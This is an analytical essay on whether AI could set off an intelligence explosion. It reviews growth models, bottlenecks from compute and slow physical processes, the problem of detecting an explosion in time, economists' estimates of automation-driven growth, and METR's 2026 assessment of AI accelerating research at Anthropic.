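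Neither number deserves much trust. Both rely on only 27 yearly observations, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the real one stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong. The higher estimate also drops to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power in another way.

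The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. But some ideas only help at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pretraining methods (those for the first and largest stage of training) improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would not help until developers had bigger computers. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large computers mainly because they knew larger computers were coming. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, they might look for different methods.

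A software-only explosion might fail even without a hard ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers the case where ρ is zero and computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. Doubling the labour alone then multiplies effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase, and r falls to a third of its value. Estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and progress slows down instead of accelerating. The two-thirds weight is uncertain, so Ho and Whitfill propose testing it, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

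### Data, and work that AI can't do

Language models learned mainly from internet text and examples that people wrote. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. Developers have partly overcome these limits in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones a computer confirms are right.

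Much of AI research gives quick, clear feedback. An AI can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. In biology, it may have to wait for cells to grow, and the results may be hard to interpret. A shortage of data could therefore limit what automated AI research produces without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues think "narrow" abilities, those useful for improving algorithms, are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones. AI could become extremely good at making training cheaper and still fall well short of superintelligence.

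Even within AI research, some work is harder to automate. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that step, the total computing power needed can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress looks explosive until the other step uses most of the computing power. The acceleration would continue only if AI started improving that step too.

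Better AI may shrink bottlenecks like the ones Thorstad describes. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, research can go at most ten times as fast as before. If AI cuts that share to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a growth model where each 1% improvement in the technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. The model covers only this obstacle and leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

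A shortage of suitable tasks in one field could also matter less if AI were improving another at the same time. In 2026, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek studied feedback between software and hardware research. According to Chan and colleagues, the study found that fast enough automation of both could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.6% and of chip progress by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises the rate of chip progress by 0.6% and of software progress by 0.5%. If only one field improved, its percentage growth rate would fall, because keeping it constant requires each 1% improvement to raise the rate of progress by 1%. But when both improve by 1%, each rate rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. This route is slower because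 it involves making chips. There are also no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

Cunningham and colleagues also worked out how strong the loop must be to sustain itself while people still do part of the research. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which means an increase of about 15% per point. They estimate that each point recently increased research effort by about 9%, based on a reported speed-up at Anthropic that they think is very likely too high. So the loop was probably still too weak to sustain itself, but they note that the effect per point has been growing.

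### How long does each round take?

A new method often has to wait for a training run before it helps, and the longest runs now take three months or more. The growth model leaves out this delay and assumes that every improvement helps as soon as someone finds it. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers can work around the delay by improving a model they have already trained, or by using more efficient methods to bring a new model to a given level sooner. It is unclear how much either approach can offset the delay.

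Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that much depends on it. If every round of improvement takes at least three months, software quality stays finite even if each round squares it. Quality can reach infinity only if AI completes infinitely many rounds in a finite time, as in Solomonoff's example of ever-faster chips. Rounds that take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on do not shrink fast enough, because their total length grows without limit. If the rounds do shrink fast enough, quality goes to infinity even if each round adds only the same small amount.

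Li and colleagues added a fixed delay to Chan and colleagues' model and found that any delay prevents software quality from reaching infinity in a finite time. Growth is still extreme. With a three-month delay and r at about 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement becomes ten-thousandfold after about six months and hundred-million-fold after another six.

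Some rounds take only seconds, such as when an AI redesigns the software tools around it, but Ord expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months, and developing a replacement for the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He thinks each kind of round probably has a minimum length, in which case an explosion might go through several phases. At first, software improves exponentially at a pace that people set. Growth then accelerates as AI makes the rounds shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster pace, and finally it levels off.

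This seems more realistic than a curve that accelerates until it reaches its limit, and it makes the value of r less decisive. Ord points out that a large speed-up could be dangerous even if progress didn't keep accelerating.

### How late would anyone know?

Ord argues that, except in special cases like the simple growth model, an observer cannot tell from changes in the growth rate whether an explosion has begun, because a singularity depends on the whole future of the curve. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure will grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite. A few months of measurements are still evidence, but the limits that decide the outcome may not have appeared yet.

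Li and colleagues calculated how long it would take to detect an explosion in a case that strongly favours the observer. In their model, improvements arrive at random, and more often as software gets better. Whether there is an explosion still depends on whether r is above 1, but the randomness makes its date uncertain. The observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the starting pace and exactly how fast the pace would rise in an explosion. The observer only has to distinguish that rise from steady growth, with at most a 5% chance of error. The table uses the value of k and the starting pace from Chan and colleagues.

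| Size of each improvement | 90% range for the infinite point | Average time until the observer can tell | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twofold | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 24.9 months | about 9 days |

Small improvements are easier to judge because there are more of them. The observer needs 130 improvements of 1%, which arrive in under seven months, or nine doublings, which take more than seventeen months. By then the pace is about ten times what it was at the start. Real observers would usually do worse, since they see model releases and published papers instead of every improvement, and they don't know the starting pace or k exactly. They might also have useful information that the model leaves out, such as how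 much of the research AI is doing. Li and colleagues present the numbers as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

Waiting for proof is therefore a poor plan if a response takes long to prepare. In the version with twofold improvements, a response that needs twelve months must start while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so on those numbers the response would have to start before AI had taken over all the research.

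Uncertainty about r also means that an explosion could come many years after full automation. Li and colleagues used a distribution for r that matches one of Ho and Whitfill's ranges, 0.73 to 2.09. About a quarter of it lies below 1, where there is no explosion. In the rest, the median time from full automation to the infinite point is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. A few years without an explosion after full automation would therefore make a high r unlikely, but would not rule out a later explosion.

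A company could also slow the loop by moving AI researchers from capabilities work to safety work. In the model of Li and colleagues, moving a fixed share of them only delays the explosion. With λ at 1.40, moving half would make the explosion take 2.6 times as long to arrive. The explosion would become ordinary exponential growth only if the share kept rising, to 47% by the time software was ten times better and 85% by the time it was a thousand times better. Even that would not guarantee that safety research kept up.

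Observers may learn more from the parts of the loop than from its overall speed. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Ord would add the current generation time, especially for the main training runs. If that time kept falling, it would be a warning even while growth still looked steady.

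## How quickly would the world change once superintelligence existed?

Vernor Vinge expected an unimaginable world within a few years of the first superintelligence, mainly because a machine could simulate the results of ideas much faster than people can. But even if a machine could design a better power station in a minute, the station would still have to be built. The speed of change therefore depends on how often progress is held up by a lack of intelligence rather than by something else, such as construction.

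### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They count the decade from when AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. That could happen before any single system is superintelligent.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. If both trends continued, developers could run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. AI research effort would grow fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, even in a conservative scenario where developers can't make training runs any larger, AI doesn't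 speed up its own improvement, and the remaining trends slow down.

Making a century of progress in a decade would take more than ten times as many researchers, because good ideas get harder to find. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, research effort must grow 600-fold over the decade. A rough calculation gives a similar number. At 4% a year, research effort would grow about fiftyfold over an ordinary century. Doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes about ten times as many researchers at every stage, so there must be about 500 times as many at the end as at the start. If researchers got in each other's way so much that doubling the pace took four times as many, the increase would have to be at least 5,000-fold. A ten-million-fold increase is far larger than either figure, and in their model it produces over 300 years of progress in the decade.

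"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a tenfold speed-up by replaying the last century at that pace. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Because people would not think any faster, the paper also describes the century happening at its normal speed with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A tenfold speed-up might therefore be enough for a singularity in the sense of change too fast for people to direct, even if nothing grew to infinity.

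The weakest step in the argument is the one from thinking to progress, because research also needs equipment and experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by supposing that a century of progress would take a 10,000-fold increase in thinking, rather than the 600-fold increase in their simple model. Their conservative scenario, in which thinking grows fivefold a year for ten years, still provides about a thousand times more than that. (One passage gives the total growth as ten billion-fold, but it should be about ten million-fold.) However, they assume that enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and more researchers can't shorten an experiment that has to run for five years.

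They reply that researchers with almost unlimited time to think would choose much better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some experiments with simulations. These are plausible ways to do more with the same equipment, but nobody knows how much more. Investors would also have good reason to pay for more laboratories. They add that the century of progress is an average, so medicine could make no progress if mathematics, computer science and computational biology moved fast enough. This makes the prediction easier to fulfil but less interesting, because a century of progress in mathematics without the same in medicine, energy and transport would leave most people's daily lives much as they were.

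### From software to factories

Software would probably change first, and chips would follow once companies had built the factories for them. The rest of the physical economy would change most slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" there, following the explosion in technology.

Today, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If AI and dexterous robots could replace nearly all skilled labour, that limit would disappear. Robots could mine the materials, assemble more robots and build the factories that make them. One estimate, based on how fast existing factories and robots produce things, is that output could double every few years or even every few months. Doubling every three years means growth of 26% a year, and doubling every six months means an economy four times as large after one year. Energy would not limit this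 growth early on, since people use only about 0.01% as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight.

The start would be slower, because people would have to build the first good robots. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots with that of "an extremely drunk person". They expect robot prices to fall as production grows, as solar panel prices did. Solar panels became more than 200 times cheaper while total capacity grew more than 100,000-fold, an average price drop of about 27% for each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same pattern, ten doublings of production would cut their price by about 96%.

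Even very fast growth takes time to become visible when it starts from a small base. Suppose an industry run entirely by robots starts at a thousandth the size of today's industry and doubles every year. After five years it is about 3% as large, and it takes ten years to catch up. If it doubles every two months, it catches up in 20 months. Superintelligence could easily exist for several years before most streets looked any different.

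### Delays that intelligence may not remove

Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because people would still need time to run experiments, create supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations.

Some of these delays are firmer than others. A government can change a regulation in a week. Supply chains take longer to change, but more money and better planning can speed that up. Some limits are close to absolute. The weather is chaotic, so no amount of intelligence will give a precise forecast a year ahead. Clinical trials mix flexible and firm delays. They often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, partly because regulators demand strong evidence and partly because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients. A superintelligence might find an early sign in the blood that predicts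 the result, but researchers would have to test whether the sign was reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) built a general theory around such delays in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they call it "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies. In their account, invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the slow process in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so better AI models don't automatically bring faster adoption.

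In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divided diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, when whole organisations and industries change their structure. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI agents early. His example is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the factory around the assembly line, which was possible because electricity could carry power to any machine. That took 40 years and required new ways of hiring and training workers.

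He also divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering a working product. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work, so even if AI did it instantly, engineers would finish only 1.5 times as many projects. But a superintelligence could also decide what to build and check that it worked, so the example applies better to AI that is good at coding than to superintelligence.

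The theory was not designed for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and the future they describe has much more advanced AI but no fast takeoff. In September 2025, they went further in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it could not overcome them by improving its own design. Narayanan was more careful in the 2026 talk, calling the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, perhaps from recursive self-improvement, makes AI's later effects very different from its earlier ones. He still denied that recursive self-improvement would automatically lead to superintelligence or a transformed economy.

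The factory owners needed 40 years partly because they had to discover the new layout and then persuade everyone to work in it. A superintelligence might find the best layout immediately. A new company that used AI for everything would have no old layout to replace or staff to retrain, and it could take customers from companies that adapted slowly. Narayanan's answer is mainly political. He thinks a world where AI systems owned and ran companies would already be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, and that policy should prevent it. He may be right, but then the delay depends on people choosing and enforcing it despite the kind of competitive pressure that Vinge thought would defeat any ban on automation.

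### The slowest task

Economists use bottlenecks to explain why huge gains in computing have not produced equally large gains in productivity. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can solve a large set of equations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which equations are worth solving. US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's argument, asks whether someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have predicted that growth would stay at 2%.

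Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Suppose a laboratory develops one drug at a time and spends 2 years designing it and 10 years testing it. If AI reduces the design time to zero, each drug takes 10 years instead of 12, so the laboratory produces only 20% more drugs.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. Let s be the share of GDP that comes from the tasks AI takes over, and suppose AI does those tasks with infinite productivity while everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

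(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) is again an elasticity of substitution, this time between one task and another. When σ is 0.5 and s is 2/12, the formula gives 1.2, as in the drug example. If σ is 1 or more, infinite productivity at any task makes total output infinite. Below 1, every task is essential.

| Tasks done with infinite productivity | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
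|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

(Output before automation is 1.)

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. On that assumption, an AI that did everything a person can do at a computer, infinitely well and at no cost, would make the economy only 19% larger.

The formula measures the immediate gain well, before anything else has had time to adjust, but its result would be absurdly small as a forecast. It leaves the former office workers idle instead of moving them to the jobs that still need people. It also assumes that infinitely productive scientists and engineers never improve a robot, a crop or a building method. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the gap between the two groups' predictions to this question of bottlenecks.

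The last few tasks to be automated matter more than all the others. With σ at 0.3, raising the automated share of the economy from 95% to 99% doubles output again, and at 100% output has no limit. If a superintelligence in a data centre can't repair a pipe or look after a confused patient at night, many weak links would remain. Good robots would remove some of them. Others might remain because people insist on a human, as many might for a judge or a kindergarten teacher.

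Weak links slow the benefits of AI more than they slow its harms. An attacker only has to break one link, and Jones gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system. Chan and colleagues similarly compare viruses with vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. The first large effects of superintelligence could therefore be harmful, even if the benefits would eventually be much larger.

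### How fast would a fully automated economy grow?

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, with AI gradually automating both production and research. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they have in American business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year, growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast relative to people as those in the computer industry, by 9.5 points a year, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If people must always do even 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which is 0.5% a year in the model.

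The 3.6 points rest on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", for which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks companies had automated each year. If the true rate of automation was half the measured rate, the data would be consistent with machines improving only 0.1 points faster than people. The two simulations also extrapolate from past rates of automation. They don't model a superintelligence that arrives in a particular year and starts automating everything it can.

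For that, it helps to start from the point where machines do every task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output is then B·K, where K is the stock of capital, such as machines and buildings, and B is how much each unit of capital produces in a year. If people reinvest a share i of output, and capital wears out at a rate δ (delta), then

growth of output = growth of B + i·B − δ

Their figures for the present economy are reinvestment of 20% of output, wear of 5% a year and capital worth 2.5 years of output, so B is 1/2.5, or 0.4. If machines never improve, growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. The US economy already grows about that fast when population growth is included, so removing people from production would not by itself cause explosive growth.

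Growth keeps rising as machines improve, because each machine produces more of the next ones. If B, the productivity of machines, rises by 4% a year, close to the figure for American business, growth starts at 7% and reaches about 11% after ten years. If B rises by 10% a year, as in computing, growth starts at 13% and passes 25% after ten years. If a superintelligence could double the productivity of all machines every year, the economy would more than double in the first year. The full model reaches infinity because it adds another loop, where extra output pays for more research and the research improves the machines faster.

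These economists doubt that the last weak links will disappear soon, though they do not deny that full automation could cause explosive growth. A review of growth models in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this position with the model of Davidson and colleagues, which allows an explosion while some weak links remain.

Much lower figures often appear in the same debate. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that put the gain at 0.7. Neither figure describes growth after full automation, so neither is evidence against a growth explosion at that point.

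### Famous proofs and ordinary productivity

In 2026 AI resolved many famous mathematical problems, including some that had gone unsolved for generations. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that US output per hour in the third quarter was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Superhuman ability in an important intellectual field can evidently exist for a while without visibly affecting the economy as a whole. This counts against the view that each laboratory breakthrough will transform the world within weeks.

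The 2.1% figure is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Mathematicians make up a tiny part of the economy, GDP does not count the value of a proof, and people may take decades to find a practical use for one. Under the weak-link formula, even infinite productivity in a field ten times as large as mathematics would barely change total output. Productivity also changes for other reasons, and nobody knows what it would have been without AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse would not have expected a different figure either, because their decade begins only when AI matches the whole human research effort. Both sides can explain the 2.1%, so it does little to decide between them.

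Evidence from the slower steps would be more useful. AI can already propose new drugs, materials and designs, so it should soon be clear whether more good proposals lead to more finished products. If the number of promising drugs grew tenfold and the number of approved medicines hardly changed, the delays would be as hard to shorten as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If trials became shorter, power stations took less time to build and robots got cheaper with every doubling of production, there would be much less reason to think that these steps would delay the effects of superintelligence.

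## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is already speeding up AI research, and at one leading company it may have doubled the pace of progress. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, credited most of the increase to AI. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

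### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on METR's assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try them. Anthropic gave METR free use of its released models but did not pay it.

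The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. METR found that Anthropic's score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the error in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR got 1.4 when it added models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

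METR's overall estimate of "about twice" therefore rests partly on the evidence that Anthropic removed. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its team members did not all agree. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can say in advance what counts as success.

METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but it thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures as a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone (2^0.8) and moved their forecast dates earlier.

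Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers go faster. METR could not describe some of what it saw, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It told readers where the gaps were and admitted that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. It also disclosed that a team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR's estimate deserves more trust than a company's claim about itself because METR chose its own methods, but it is a single group's assessment and covers only Anthropic.

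### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from its public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

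On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what its current models had done. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had reached the opposite conclusion about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, in a safety document dated one day earlier. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other where the research is heading. But the filing is partly a forecast, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement that agrees with METR's.

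Anthropic's public risk report had been more reassuring in August, calling the speed-up significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

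METR had found more basic faults in Anthropic's February report, which relied on a survey of staff. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The report also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

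### What the companies count

The companies publish figures of their own, and each counts something different. Chan and colleagues collected several of them:

- AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved for use rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This counts who wrote the code, however useful it was.
- In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work by itself, with people supervising it only in broad terms. By August it did 26%. This figure comes closer to measuring automation, because somebody has to hand over a whole piece of work.
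- OpenAI reported that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and that agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google made a similar statement about almost all work that involves code. These statements show how widely staff use AI. A team that consulted a chatbot once a day would count as much as one that had handed over everything.

The rise from 1% to 26% is the most striking of these, but its direct effect on research speed is modest. If AI takes over 26% of the work and people do the remaining 74% at their old speed, they finish in 74% of the time, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast. For the staff to be ten times as productive, AI would also have to make them more than seven times as fast at everything they still do or supervise. The 26% may include work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

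Anthropic describes a trend towards AI that designs and develops its own successor, but says AI has not reached that point. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers told METR about "signs of life".

### More code is not equally more progress

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 20 choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI writes the code eight times as fast, the same work takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done. Even if AI writes the code instantly, the other work still takes 20 hours, so the pace can at most double, as long as every project needs the same mix of coding and other work.

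Researchers can change the mix, however. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added about eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this implies more than a twofold uplift from coding agents alone, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If research output is the square root of the product of code and other work, and the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The gain is larger than in the fixed-mix example because researchers now write code for things they used to do without, such as an extra check or a better display of the results.

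The result depends heavily on this proviso. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, and half the jobs are barely worth doing, an eightfold increase in code is only a twofold increase in useful code. The formula then gives √2, or about 1.4. Kwa acknowledged that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. A count of lines can't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show what the lines were for.

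Faster researchers also don't speed up progress by the same amount, because progress depends on computing power too. Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster the researchers must be. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms normally account for half to two-thirds of the improvement and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, since AI may not have caused the whole speed-up. Finding better algorithms takes researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers have sped up, they must be working about 4 to 9 times as fast, which is the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

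Cotra then raises the figure to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and later ones take more work. By her estimate, Anthropic is gaining as much from AI as it would if every researcher could do ten days' work in one. The estimate depends heavily on METR's uncertain twofold figure and on the assumption that researchers and experiments matter equally. With a speed-up of 1.3 and the same assumptions, algorithms would have to improve about 1.5 times as fast, and the uplift at the start would be only a little over twofold.

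### Asking researchers how much faster they are

Anthropic's staff gave an even higher figure than Cotra's. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason, since people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 controlled trial, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer on tasks with AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools were making them faster.

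That trial tested the tools of early 2025. Today's tools are much better, but the trial is now hard to repeat. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that more and more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thought developers were probably faster than a year before, but called its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

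In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People use some of the time they save on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which tend to be worth less.

Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares two estimates of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic. When the company tested an early version of Mythos in the spring, its staff estimated on average that the model made them four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thought the true figure was about 1.6, which Todd calculated would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt argued that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic valued keeping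 its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each real hour. He thought this was very unlikely.

If the staff exaggerated as much in October as Greenblatt thought they had in the spring, their estimate of 12 would really be about 5. That is still a large uplift and fits Cotra's range for what a doubling needs at the start. The doubters have also been wrong. Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). So the staff polls are poor evidence of the size of the uplift, but discounting them heavily has led to forecasts that were too low.

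### Time horizons

METR also tests AI models directly, so the results don't depend on how productive people feel. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and measures how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of five hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. It may finish each of them in twenty minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep working.

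METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). From 2019 to 2025 as a whole, it doubled a little less than twice a year, so the four-month figure probably describes more recent progress. At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that progress was getting harder to measure.

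Long horizons are harder to measure than short ones. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone. The model had also solved so much of the test that it would have been hard to distinguish from a better one. METR has since added much longer tasks, which helps with these problems but makes comparisons with older results less exact.

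A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that nobody checks. Todd put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at only about an hour when the model had to succeed 80% of the time. A company can tolerate frequent failures if a computer can quickly tell good work from bad, because the model can simply try again. But if a person has to spend a day checking whether the model succeeded, much of the benefit is lost.

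The main skill that time horizons leave out is judgement, such as choosing a research direction. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. When a model chooses a research direction, that feedback comes months later or not at all. METR therefore added some tasks that need judgement in its November update. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

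### Can AI tell which research is worth doing?

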